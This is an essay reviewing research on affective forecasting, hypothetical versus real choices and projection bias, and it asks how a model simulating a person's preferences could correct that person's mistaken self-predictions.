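Levine and colleagues then did a meta-analysis of 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. Overall, people overestimated their feelings by 0.55 standard deviations. The size of the error depended on what researchers asked after the event and when they asked it. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had led much of the earlier research, recalculated the results for questions about the event, and the last column of the table gives their figures.

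| Question about experienced feelings | Average overestimate (standard deviations) | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| In general, after a delay | 0.80 | |
| In general, immediately | 0.16 | |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies |

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, argued that the meta-analysis left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion and miscoded some of those it included. They also objected that it mixed ordinary conditions with experimental ones that researchers had designed to reduce or reverse the bias, and that it counted a question as "delayed" even if only two minutes had passed since the event, when people were surely still thinking about it.

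Wilson and Gilbert had other explanations for the new experiments. The election study included students who didn't care much about the outcome, and it had not adjusted for how happy each student was to begin with. The extra exam questions might have worked like the football diary, by making students focus less on the grade. And people who expect an event to affect them strongly may be more likely to read a general question as being about that event, in which case focalism would cause the misreading.

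Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) defended the meta-analysis and tested some of these explanations in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. When they adjusted for initial happiness and kept only students to whom the election mattered, the correlation between forecasts and feelings about the result was 0.93. Students who answered the extra exam questions expected to think about their grade as much as the others did, so the questions don't seem to have worked like the diary. Students who rated the election as more important were not noticeably more likely to misread the general question.

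They also ran an experiment on short delays. Ninety-four people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Other people read the whole article. Those who rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33, those who first answered questions about things like the quality of the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. A two-minute delay can therefore make a large difference. But even the people who answered at once felt somewhat better than the first group had predicted. That gap was not statistically significant, though a modest overestimate would be easy to miss with about 90 people in each group.

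Wilson and Gilbert's recalculation suggests that people also overestimate their feelings about an event itself, by roughly a third to half of a standard deviation. This is compatible with the reply by Levine and colleagues, which shows that the error remains larger for general questions after a delay, even if one accepts most of the recoding. The meta-analysis had only seven studies for each of the two types of question about the event, so decisions about a few of them change the averages considerably. Neither side disputes that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood.

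### Larger studies of the same people

In a later study, *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) followed 643 students from two weeks before an exam until two days after they learned their grade. The students predicted how strong and how frequent their feelings about the grade would be, and how much the grade would affect their overall mood. They also answered the usual question about their feelings in general. The researchers posted their hypotheses before collecting the data. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

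| What the students predicted (nine-point scales) | Average overestimate | Spread of individual errors (standard deviation) | Squared error removed by subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 2.02 | 2.18 | 46% |
| How often they would have feelings about the grade | 1.16 | 2.27 | 21% |
| Effect of the grade on overall mood | 0.55 | 2.16 | 6% |
| Strength of their feelings about the grade | 0.36 | 2.27 | 2% |

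Students overestimated the strength of their feelings about the grade, but by much less than they overestimated their feelings in general. This result falls between the two sides of the dispute. Students who overestimated how often they would think about the grade also tended to overestimate how often they would have feelings about it, which is consistent with focalism. In a second study, of 706 Americans around the 2016 presidential election, people again predicted how strong their feelings would be more accurately than how often they would have them or how much their mood would be affected. Their overestimate of the effect on mood grew as time passed.

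Doré et al. (2016) asked people to forecast their feelings about the September 11 attacks several years ahead. Lench and colleagues also cite the results as evidence that people can predict how strongly they will feel about an event when it comes to mind.

Reviewers still describe overestimation as common. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) also applies it to judgements about other people's lives. For example, people judging how happy a blind person is tend to imagine becoming blind rather than being blind.

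But people do not always overestimate how strongly they will feel. In *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, Christophe and Hansenne (2021) had 295 people at a Belgian university hospital choose an event in their own lives that was almost certain to happen four weeks later, such as buying a home or having dinner at a mother-in-law's. They predicted how they would feel about it from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), then reported their feelings within eight hours of the event. The forecasts averaged 6.99 and the reports 7.49. People felt better than they had expected after both good and bad events, though the difference was larger for bad ones. The results for bad events fit the impact bias, but those for good events show the opposite error.

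### The average error and the correlation

These average errors could all be zero even if individual forecasts were useless, so the correlation between forecasts and feelings matters too. *The accuracy or inaccuracy of affective forecasts* (Mathieu and Gosling, 2012) reanalysed 16 studies in which the same people predicted and later reported their feelings. The correlation averaged 0.28, according to Levine and colleagues. The nearest comparable estimate of the average error is 0.55 standard deviations, from Levine and colleagues' own meta-analysis, which also includes studies that compared one group's forecasts with another group's feelings.

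A correlation of 0.28 means that people who expect to feel worse than others tend to feel worse, but the tendency is weak. So when Mathieu and Gosling conclude that people are better forecasters by this measure, the comparison is with a low standard. Passing moods and careless answers will have lowered the correlation somewhat.

### What a simulator could correct

A simulator could use results like these to correct a person's own forecast by subtracting the average error. Among the students whom Lench and colleagues followed, this would have removed 46% of the squared error in forecasts of general feelings, but only 2% in forecasts of how strongly they would feel about the grade. The average error in the grade forecasts was small, and subtracting it would not have reduced the spread of individual errors.

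A simulator has to learn how to correct people's predictions of their feelings from similar events and similar questions. If it had learned from the football studies to expect less joy than people predict, it would have made the forecasts of good events in Christophe and Hansenne's study less accurate. A simulator could also learn that people recover faster from setbacks they can explain away, which participants in Gilbert and colleagues' experiments failed to foresee.

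Knowing how weakly forecasts relate to feelings would also help, because a simulator could then give extreme forecasts less weight. But at a correlation of 0.28, even the best straight-line adjustment of people's forecasts would leave 92% of the variation in their feelings unexplained (1 − 0.28²). A simulator that had only these forecasts would do little better than one that predicted the average feeling for everyone.

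To do much better, a simulator would need information about what makes one person's feelings differ from another's. Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) studied people high in anxious attachment, who tend to worry that a partner will leave or doesn't love them enough. They were less happy than other people in a new relationship, but their forecasts hardly reflected this. A simulator given a measure of someone's anxiety about relationships could therefore adjust that person's forecast. Such adjustments won't always be available. Christophe and Hansenne measured extraversion, neuroticism, optimism and emotional intelligence, and none of them was related to how far people's forecasts were off.

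Some of the remaining error depends on events that haven't happened yet. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a car battery that dies the week after a tenure decision. A simulator can predict from knowledge of people in general that something will distract Maria from a break-up, but not whether it will be a new job or her mother's illness.

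## Imagined situations compared with real ones

People also predict what they would do in situations they have never been in, as Maria would if she imagined sharing a vegetarian kitchen. Researchers can test such predictions by asking some people what they would do in a situation and staging it for others. The first group's predictions often differ from the second group's behavior, sometimes enormously, though not always in the same direction. Some of the reasons for this difference have nothing to do with people misjudging themselves.

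### Harassment and racist remarks

In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) asked 197 young women to imagine a job interview for a research assistant position. In the scenario, a 32-year-old male interviewer asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether it is important for women to wear bras to work. The women had to write how they thought they would react, not how they thought they should.

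The researchers then advertised such a job and interviewed 50 women who applied. A randomly chosen half heard the same three questions among ordinary ones. The other half heard questions that were about as surprising but not sexual, such as whether people found the applicant morbid.

Of the women who only imagined the interview, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one of the three questions, and 16% said they would leave. None of the 25 women who were actually asked the questions refused or left. Nine asked the interviewer why he wanted to know, most of them at the end, when they had a chance to ask questions. No refusals among 25 women is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 14%, but not with one of 68%. The real applicants were three years older on average and presumably wanted the job, which might explain a small part of the gap.

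The women also seem to have misjudged how they would feel. Of those imagining the interview, 27% expected to be angry and 2% afraid. After the real one, 40% of the women who had heard the sexual questions reported at least some fear, and 16% reported anger. This comparison is rough, because the applicants rated a list of mood words and the other women described their reactions to a written scenario. But the applicants who were more afraid were also less likely to challenge the interviewer (a correlation of −0.40), while their anger made no measurable difference. Women who don't expect to be afraid may therefore be overlooking what would stop them from challenging the interviewer.

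Kerry Kawakami and colleagues found a similar gap in 2009 between predicted and actual responses to a racist remark. A white man made the remark about a Black man who had just left the room, and participants then chose one of the two as a partner for a word puzzle. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Why racial prejudice persists*, 75% of those who read about the incident and 83% of those who watched a video of it predicted that they would choose the Black man, but 71% of those who saw it in person chose the white man. York University, where Kawakami worked, gives this last figure as 63%. National Geographic's *People overestimate their reactions to racism* reports that those who saw the incident in person were also no more distressed than people who had heard no remark.

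Kawakami's co-author John Dovidio attributes the muted reactions to unconscious bias. The psychologists Eliot Smith and Diane Mackie offered a more forgiving explanation in a commentary that Yale Daily News describes. People who imagine the incident think of themselves as believers in equality, while people in the laboratory may think of themselves mainly as research participants who are supposed to cooperate. If so, the result is weaker evidence of unconscious bias, but the predictions were still wrong, because people did not foresee which role they would take on.

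Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019), in *Confronting intergroup bias*, reviewed research on racism and sexism and concluded that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them. Two of the three had worked on the original experiment, so independent results matter more. Crosby and Wilson (2015), in *Let's Not, and Say We Would*, ran a similar experiment with 72 people, using a homophobic slur. Nearly half of those who imagined hearing the slur said they would confront the speaker, but none of those who actually heard it did. Because this experiment differed from the original, it is better evidence that people overestimate how often they would confront a speaker than of how large the overestimate is.

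### Predicted and actual generosity

In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked students whether they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity sale. Eighty-three percent predicted they would buy at least one, but only 43% did. In another experiment, people predicted they would give a charity an average of $2.44 of a $5 payment, while people who actually had the choice gave an average of $1.53.

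The students in these experiments were much less optimistic about each other. They expected 56% of their fellow students to buy a flower and other participants to give $1.83. So they understood fairly well how such situations affect people in general, and their overestimates of their own generosity can't have come only from ignorance of the situation. The later research by Balcetis and Dunning that The Psychologist describes supports this, but because Dunning worked on both, it is a less independent check than research from another laboratory would be.

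### Moral dilemmas with real consequences

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Psychologists have put this dilemma and many variants to thousands of people, nearly always as stories. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a version with mice. They told 192 students that in 20 seconds a very painful but non-lethal electric shock would go to a cage of five mice, unless the student pressed a button to divert it to a cage with one mouse. Another 83 students read a description of the same choice. In the laboratory, 84% of students pressed the button, while 66% of those who read the description said they would.

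No mouse received a shock, and many students suspected that none would. On average, students put the chance of no shock at 55%. Only 12 were certain of it, and most felt very uncomfortable. Bostyn and colleagues got the same results when they left out the most sceptical students, but a choice whose consequences people doubt is still an imperfect substitute for a real one.

People are sometimes less ready to sacrifice one for many than they predict, the opposite of what the mouse experiment might suggest. *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* cites an earlier experiment by Colman, Gold and Pulford, who also wrote that paper. Participants could click a switch to make one child in a Ugandan orphanage lose a meal instead of five others. Among British participants, 91% predicted that they would click it, and 80% did so when the meals were real. Among Chinese participants, the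 figures were 73% and 49%. Raising the predicted figures to match the pattern in the mouse experiment would therefore have made them less accurate.

The table shows how well a simulator could predict the real choices in these studies by copying what people say they would do, assuming that the people who imagined a situation and those who faced it were otherwise alike. The third column of figures gives the highest share of correct predictions that copying could achieve, if as many people as possible acted as they said. The last column gives the share of correct predictions from always guessing the more common real choice.

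| Response | Predicted | Actual | Copying, at best | Same guess for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harassing question | 68% | 0% | 32% | 100% |
| Choosing the man who made a racist remark (after reading about it) | 25% | 71% | 54% | 71% |
| Buying a flower for charity | 83% | 43% | 60% | 57% |
| Sending the shock to one mouse | 66% | 84% | 82% | 84% |
| Taking one child's meal (British) | 91% | 80% | 89% | 80% |
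| Taking one child's meal (Chinese) | 73% | 49% | 76% | 51% |

In half of the rows, even knowing exactly what each person would say is less useful than knowing what most people do. In the other half, copying people's predictions could work better, but only if those predictions were very good at identifying who would act.

### Whether imagined choices identify who will act

Before they faced the mice, the students had judged ten hypothetical dilemmas. Bostyn and colleagues found no detectable link between students' willingness to sacrifice one for many in these dilemmas and whether they pressed the button. Among students who only read about the mice, the same judgements predicted what they said they would do. The researchers concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

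That conclusion was too strong. The psychologists Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in another do not show that the links differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that their study was far too small for this test to settle the question, but they still thought it more likely than not that the links differ.

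Bostyn's group then ran a larger study with human targets, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, in which 794 participants chose between letting two people receive a painful shock and having a third person receive it instead. The targets were working with the researchers, and this time the shocks were real. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately predict" the real choices, according to the study's summary. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

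Hypothetical answers can predict real choices even years later. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) gave 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley problems four or five years earlier a version in which the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses. Their old answers predicted their new choices to a statistically significant degree. About 80% of the sample came from the top and bottom quarters on a measure of "dark" and "light" personality traits, such as narcissism and faith in humanity, so the link may be stronger or weaker in an ordinary population.

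Measurement noise probably explains some of the weakness in these links. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes the evidence that judgements about dilemmas predict behaviour as mixed, and notes that many studies measured either the judgement or the behaviour only once. Measuring only once lowers the correlations, as it does with single survey answers.

Simulators that learn mainly from surveys may also learn real links between personality and answers to moral questions that don't hold for behavior. In the mouse study, students who scored higher on psychopathic traits, or who enjoyed effortful thinking more, were more willing to sacrifice one for many in the stories, but neither trait predicted who pressed the real button. Dickinson likewise found that the links between personality and hypothetical choices in his earlier study did not carry over to choices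 about real bonuses. However, people's tendency to check their first intuition, which he measured with short puzzles, predicted both hypothetical and real choices.

### Stated and actual payments

Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies and found that stated amounts were 21% too high on average. The bias was larger for more valuable products, and when researchers inferred the amount indirectly, for example from choices between products at different prices, instead of asking for it. A meta-analysis by Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) covered 28 studies and found a median overstatement of 35%, with much larger ones in some studies.

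A modest error in amounts can produce a large error in yes/no predictions, so an overstatement of 21% can be consistent with the daffodil sale, where almost twice as many students predicted a purchase as made one. Suppose everybody overstates what they would pay by exactly 21% and a product costs $10. Everyone whose true limit is between $8.26 and $10 will say they would buy it and then won't. If many people are in that range, the seller will expect far too many sales.

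For products like those in the studies, a simulator could divide every stated amount by 1.21. As with forecasts of feelings, this would remove only the average error.

### Treatment choices made in advance

Many people state in advance whether they would want life-sustaining treatment, such as a ventilator, if they became too ill to decide. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) reviewed research on how often these choices change. In 17 of the 24 studies that reported the share of people whose preferences stayed the same, that share was above 70%. Choices to refuse treatment were generally more stable than choices to receive it. Seriously ill patients also changed their minds less than older people without a serious illness.

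Agreement of 70% is more or less reassuring depending on how many people choose each option. If 80% of a group refuse a treatment each time, 68% will give the same answer twice even if nobody's first answer helps predict their second, by the same arithmetic as for Maria's answers about trust. Agreement slightly above 70% could therefore occur even when individuals are often inconsistent.

Even perfectly stable preferences would not show that people had correctly predicted what they would want. The studies mostly compare one advance answer with another, and someone who wrongly believes that a ventilator always means permanent unconsciousness can refuse it consistently for ten years. Nine of the studies examined whether people's preferences changed when their health did, and found no consistent relationship. That is mildly encouraging, but people whose health has declined may not yet be in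 the situation where doctors would use their advance choice. In that situation the patient often can't speak, so no one can learn what they would now choose. Predictions made by relatives and algorithms are hard to check for the same reason.

### Life with an illness

Conditions are easier to study when patients can report how they feel. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 people on dialysis with 49 similar healthy people. Dialysis patients typically spend several hours, three times a week, connected to a machine that filters their blood. For a week, everyone in both groups carried a handheld computer that prompted them at unpredictable moments to record their mood.

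The researchers found no evidence that the dialysis patients were less happy than the healthy group. Yet healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected their mood to be much worse. They apparently did not foresee how much they would get used to it.

With only 49 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in mood. The most unwell patients may also have been less likely to take part, and illness may change what a person means by a "pleasant" mood. Levine and colleagues' objection about break-ups and elections could also apply here, since some healthy people may have predicted how they would feel about dialysis rather than how they would feel on an ordinary day as a patient. Recording moods at random moments avoids memory errors in the patients' reports, but it can't show how the healthy people understood the question.

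In *Mispredicting and Misremembering*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) followed the same people through the opposite change, from illness towards health. They asked patients waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life after it. Those who received a kidney did report a better quality of life than before, but they had overestimated the improvement, despite knowing a great deal about kidney disease. This fits the impact bias and makes it less likely that the dialysis finding arose only from comparing different people.

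### Ignorance, appearances and changed preferences

Suppose Maria says at thirty that she would refuse dialysis, but at sixty, when her kidneys are failing, she accepts it and wants to continue. At least three explanations could account for why she chose differently from what she predicted.

She may not have known what dialysis is like. At thirty she thought it meant constant misery, and she would not want to live in constant misery at either age. When she finds that most of her week is bearable, she corrects a belief without changing what she wants from life. Her earlier answer was a mistake by her own standards, and better information could have prevented it. The women who did not expect to be frightened in the job interview may have made the same kind of mistake. Bostyn and colleagues also cite experiments in which people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save many in virtual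 reality than when reading a story. The real mice shifted people's choices in the same direction, which suggests that some of the gap came from how little a written story conveys.

Alternatively, Maria may have said she would refuse because she wanted to look good. Perhaps refusing sounded brave, or she didn't want her family to think she would become a burden, though she privately suspected that she would accept. In that case, she predicted her choice correctly but reported a different one. Bostyn and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the reluctance to shock a hypothetical mouse. People may also deceive themselves, which is harder to detect because a promise of anonymity would not change their answer. People want to look good in real situations too, which may be why someone gives money to a charity collector or stays polite to an interviewer.

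Finally, Maria's preferences may have changed. At thirty she knew exactly what dialysis involved and cared more about her independence than about living longer. At sixty she cares more about seeing her grandchildren grow up. More information or privacy would not have changed her answer at thirty, because it correctly described what she wanted then.

In this last case, Maria's preference changed, so whether she made an error depends on what she was answering. "I want my doctors to withhold dialysis" expresses a wish, and the later change does not make it false. "If I ever need dialysis, I will not want it" is a forecast, and it turned out wrong because she expected her preferences to stay the same, not because she misjudged a fixed preference.

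The change in preference may also be brief. Colman and colleagues suggest that the mouse results could reflect what the economist George Loewenstein calls a hot-cold empathy gap, in which people in a calm state underestimate how much fear, pain or another strong feeling will change what they want. They think this could also explain why participants in FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues' *What we say and what we do* (2012) gave up less money to spare someone an electric shock than people had said they would. A person who chooses differently while frightened may return to their old preference an hour later, and it isn't obvious which preference a simulator should treat as the person's own.

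Researchers can't always tell a changed preference from the same preference applied to new facts. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, participants watched the shocks their choice caused and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, many of them to share the pain more fairly, a reason that didn't apply the first time. Bostyn reports that the first choice did not help predict the second. A retest would count the people who switched as inconsistent, though someone who had believed all along in sharing burdens would have had to switch.

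The dialysis study can't show which explanation is right for patients in general either, because it measured mood rather than preference. It is good evidence that healthy people don't know how patients feel. But patients who feel as cheerful as their neighbours might still give up a great deal to be well, and what they value may or may not have changed.

Each explanation calls for a different correction to a simulator. If Maria at thirty is misinformed, a simulator trained on data from thousands of dialysis patients could predict her later choice better than she can. If she is keeping up appearances, the simulator needs evidence of what people like her do, since more of her own statements may be distorted in the same way. If her preferences will change, accurate simulators of her at thirty and at sixty would disagree, with the first refusing dialysis and the second accepting it.

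## Purchase records and the model of projection bias

People who misjudge their future preferences often expect some change, but too little. This tendency is called projection bias. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) gives a formula for the size of the error for any change in taste. Other researchers have since looked for the bias in sales records, which show what people did with their own money.

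### The formula

Let u(c, s) be the utility, roughly the enjoyment, that a person gets from consuming c when she is in state s. For example, c could be a meal and s her hunger, but s can also stand for an addiction, a mood or the weather. She is now in state s′ and wants to predict how much she will enjoy c later, in state s. Her prediction is

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

The first part uses her true future taste, and the second uses her present taste. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight she wrongly gives to her present taste. If α = 0, she predicts her future taste correctly. If α = 1, she expects her taste to stay the same, which is a no-change forecast.

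Suppose a meal is worth 10 to someone who is hungry and 2 to someone who is full, and α = 0.4.

| State now | State this evening | Predicted value of the meal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Hungry | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 | 10 |
| Hungry | Full | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 | 2 |

Both people know which way their taste will change, but they expect a change of 4.8 points when the real change is 8. One forecast is 3.2 points too low and the other 3.2 too high. In a group with equal numbers of each, the average error would be zero, so subtracting it wouldn't improve the forecasts, and a simulator would need data on who was hungry when they answered.

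Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that a single α is too simple. It implies that people are as bad at imagining thirst as at imagining a cocaine addiction, and that a hungry person predicts fullness as badly as a full person predicts hunger. The model also assumes that people foresee which way their tastes will change. The one possible exception they knew of was noise, which people seem to expect to get used to but which in fact irritates them more and more.

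### Snacks chosen a week ahead

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. Each person chose between fruit and less healthy snacks, such as chocolate bars and crisps, for delivery a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people would be hungry. The researchers told each person whether the snack would arrive just after lunch or in the late afternoon. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

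| | For a time when they would be hungry | For a time when they would be full |
|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose while full | 56% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, since more of them chose an unhealthy snack for the late afternoon. But their present hunger also influenced their choices, even though it would not affect how hungry they were a week later.

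Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating the 78% and 26% as true preferences, because those people chose in the same state, hungry or full, in which they would eat. The two figures differ by 52 percentage points, which is the adjustment that accurate prediction would require. People who were full and choosing for an afternoon when they would be hungry adjusted by 30 points, which gives an α of about 0.42. People who were hungry and choosing for a time when they would be full adjusted by 36, which gives about 0.31. These values are rough, because each group had only 50 people and the share who choose a snack does not measure how much anyone enjoys it.

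A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again. Of the 99 people who had chosen fruit, about 70 now took an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Projection bias can't explain most of this, because even among people who were full both times, 62% of those who had chosen fruit changed their minds. Read and van Leeuwen think that people give extra weight to immediate pleasure, and that many had chosen fruit in advance because they wanted their future selves to show more restraint. If so, the 78% and 26% reflect good intentions as well as tastes, which makes the values of α calculated from them less reliable.

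A simulator that copied each person's advance choice would have correctly predicted whether they ended up taking a healthy or unhealthy snack in about 125 of 200 cases, while guessing "unhealthy" for everyone would have been right in about 166.

### Coats ordered on cold days

Loewenstein and colleagues also applied their model to goods that last. Suppose a shopper would wear a coat on 100 days. Each day's wear is worth $1 to her on average but $1.50 in weather as cold as today's, and the coat costs $110. The coat is worth $100 to her in total, so she shouldn't buy it. But with an α of 0.4, she expects each day's wear to be worth $1.20 (0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $1.50), or $120 in total, and orders the coat. If it arrives on a day of average weather, she values it at $100 and sends it back.

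On a mild day, she might instead pass up a coat that is worth its price. But she can still buy it another day, whereas a purchase is usually harder to undo. People with projection bias will therefore buy too much overall if they have many opportunities to shop.

Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, tested the prediction about returns using catalogue orders for cold-weather items. They estimated that the probability of a return rose by 3.95 percent when the order-date temperature was 30°F (about 17°C) lower. If this is a proportional increase, a 15% return rate, for example, would rise to about 15.6%. The effect is small, but returns probably reveal only some of the mistakes, since people may keep a coat they regret buying to avoid the trouble of returning it.

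Returns are better evidence of projection bias than orders. A cold morning might remind someone that her old coat has a hole in it, or suggest that a hard winter is coming. These are sensible reasons to order a coat, but they give her no extra reason to return it. According to the economist Frank Schilbach's lecture slides, *Psychology and Economics* (2020), the comparison also holds constant the temperature on the day the item arrives, which could itself affect returns.

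Ordinary impulse buying is also less likely to explain catalogue orders for coats than purchases of chocolate bars, because the customer has to wait for the coat. But cold weather might attract customers who return more of what they buy, or keep people indoors, where they order more carelessly. Either would increase returns even if nobody misjudged their future tastes.

Conlin and colleagues also estimated the size of the bias with a structural model, which describes how customers decide what to order and what to return. They chose the α that best fit the records. The estimate depends on the model's other assumptions, such as how much trouble a return causes the customer.

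### Cars, houses and cinema tickets

Busse, Pope and colleagues analysed more than forty million vehicle transactions and four million house purchases in *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* (2012). They found that the weather at the time of purchase strongly affected whether people chose a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car. According to Schilbach, people bought more convertibles on good-weather days and more four-wheel drives on bad-weather days.

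Convertibles sell better in summer, so the researchers looked at whether the weather was unusual for the time of year. This also makes learning about the weather an unlikely explanation, because buyers can learn very little from one warm day in March about the weather over the years they will own a car.

Weather could also affect which cars people buy without anyone making a mistake. A test drive with the roof down tells a buyer more on a warm day, and someone who has already decided on a convertible may wait for sunshine before visiting the dealer. Neither buyer should be more likely to regret the purchase. But Schilbach reports that people were more likely to return a convertible if they had bought it on a good-weather day, and a four-wheel drive if they had bought it on a bad-weather day. This suggests that some of the purchases were mistakes.

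The evidence from houses is weaker. A swimming pool or central air conditioning added more to a house's value when the buyer signed the contract in summer than in winter, but summer buyers may differ from winter buyers. For example, families with children may prefer to move during the school holidays and may value a pool more all year round. Summer buyers can also use the pool sooner, though a few extra months should add little to the price of something that lasts for decades.

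Weather may also affect purchases by changing what people pay attention to. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Seduction of a Sunny Day* points out that on the first warm day of summer it is easy to picture driving a convertible along an open road, and much harder to picture driving to work in the snow six months later. A buyer who doesn't think about winter makes a different mistake from one who thinks about it but overestimates how much she will enjoy the car then.

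Buchheim and Kolaska studied a simpler purchase in *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor Movie Tickets*. An advance ticket for an outdoor cinema is valid for one date, so only the weather on that date should matter, and customers can look up a reliable forecast. Yet the weather at the time of purchase heavily influenced orders, and the rational explanations the researchers considered could not fully account for this.

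The results fit projection bias, but they also fit two other psychological explanations. A customer who buys a ticket in the sunshine may know that it could rain but underestimate how much she will dislike sitting in the rain, which is projection bias. Or the sunshine may have made her think of the outdoor cinema. Or she may expect the sunshine to last, which is an error about the weather, not her tastes. A simulator could correct that error with a weather forecast, without an estimate of α.

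### Projection bias and overconfidence about self-control

The cause of a mistaken purchase can be hard to identify. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied three health clubs in New England, where members who had chosen a flat monthly fee ended up paying about $17 per visit when they could have paid $10. DellaVigna and Malmendier think that these members overestimated their future self-control. Loewenstein and colleagues, who describe the study, add that the members may have signed up in a burst of enthusiasm and expected it to last.

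Forecasts about smoking are similarly ambiguous. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey of American high school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, in which 15% predicted that they might still be smoking in five years, but 42% were. This could be projection bias, because students who were not yet addicted may have underestimated future cravings. But heavy smokers, who already knew what cravings were like, were also too optimistic about quitting. Of these, 68% expected to be smoking five years later, but 80% were still smoking at least half a pack a day.

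Schilbach suggests separating the explanations by varying the state in which people make a prediction. Projection bias should make the error depend on that state, whereas people can be overconfident about self-control in any state. He describes a study by Badger and colleagues in which 13 people recovering from heroin addiction said what they would pay for an extra dose of a substitute drug the following week. The median was $60 when they answered two hours before their regular dose and $35 just after it. Their craving when they answered should not have affected what the drug would be worth to them a week later. The sample is tiny, but the pattern fits projection bias.

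Experience doesn't seem to remove the bias. People tend to value an object more once they own it, and they underestimate this effect. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin's working paper (2002) reports an experiment in which 22 people imagined owning a coffee mug and predicted they would sell it for an average of $3.27. Once they had the mug, they wanted $4.56. In a later experiment, described in the 2003 paper, people made offers for objects others owned. Their offers were too low at first but improved over five rounds of feedback. When the researchers introduced a new object of similar value, the offers were too low again. People had learned what to offer for one object without learning that owners in general want more. A simulator trained on many such sales might learn the general rule.

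### Correcting a forecast made in another state

If a simulator knew a person's α and how much she values something now, it could work backwards from her forecast to her true future taste:

u(c, s) = (forecast − α × present value) / (1 − α)

When the full person in the first example predicts that a meal will be worth 6.8 this evening, the simulator correctly calculates its value as (6.8 − 0.4 × 2) / 0.6 = 10. For the hungry person's forecast of 5.2, it correctly calculates (5.2 − 0.4 × 10) / 0.6 = 2.

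Correcting a forecast with the wrong α can make it worse. Suppose the simulator uses an α of 0.4, but the full person's α is only 0.1. She predicts 9.2, an error of 0.8, and the simulator changes this to 14, an error of 4. In this example, the correction increases the error whenever her true α is below 0.25. Using an average α from other people could therefore worsen the forecasts of people who predict their own tastes unusually well. If her α is 1, her forecast contains no information about her future taste, so no formula can recover that taste from it.

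It may be easier to ask her again when she is hungry. According to the model, a forecast has no projection bias if the person makes it in the same state she will be in when she chooses. The snack experiment suggests that even this forecast would need a separate correction for good intentions. A simulator built from a single interview may have data from only one state, and if it keeps using the preference recorded then, it behaves like a person whose α is 1.

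### From hunger to moral values

Loewenstein and colleagues consider the evidence on hunger especially valuable because people have so much experience of being hungry. If people mispredict a change they go through every day, they could easily mispredict changes they have never been through. This is a reason to suspect that Maria, at thirty, underestimates how much her view of factory farming could change in ten years. But it is weak evidence about how much her view will change, or in which direction.

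A person who has just eaten knows that she will be hungry again and roughly how hunger will change her tastes. Maria doesn't know whether she will come to care more about farm animals or less. The formula can't be used to predict this, because it describes only how people misjudge a given change in taste. Suppose she rates her agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical at 3 on the seven-point scale, and predicts that it will still be 3 when she is forty. With any α below 1, the correction gives (3 − α × 3) / (1 − α) = 3. So if Maria predicts that her rating won't change, a simulator that relies on this formula will predict the same.

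An α estimated from snacks or coats may also be wrong for moral views, since Loewenstein and colleagues don't expect even thirst and addiction to have the same α. And researchers can observe the same person hungry and full many times in a week, but they can't repeatedly observe her before and after a lasting change in her values.

Hunger and moral views also change for different reasons. A person who gets hungry in the afternoon doesn't conclude that she was wrong to turn down a second helping at lunch. But if Maria changes her mind about factory farming because she heard an argument or learned more about how farms treat animals, she may well conclude that her earlier view was wrong.

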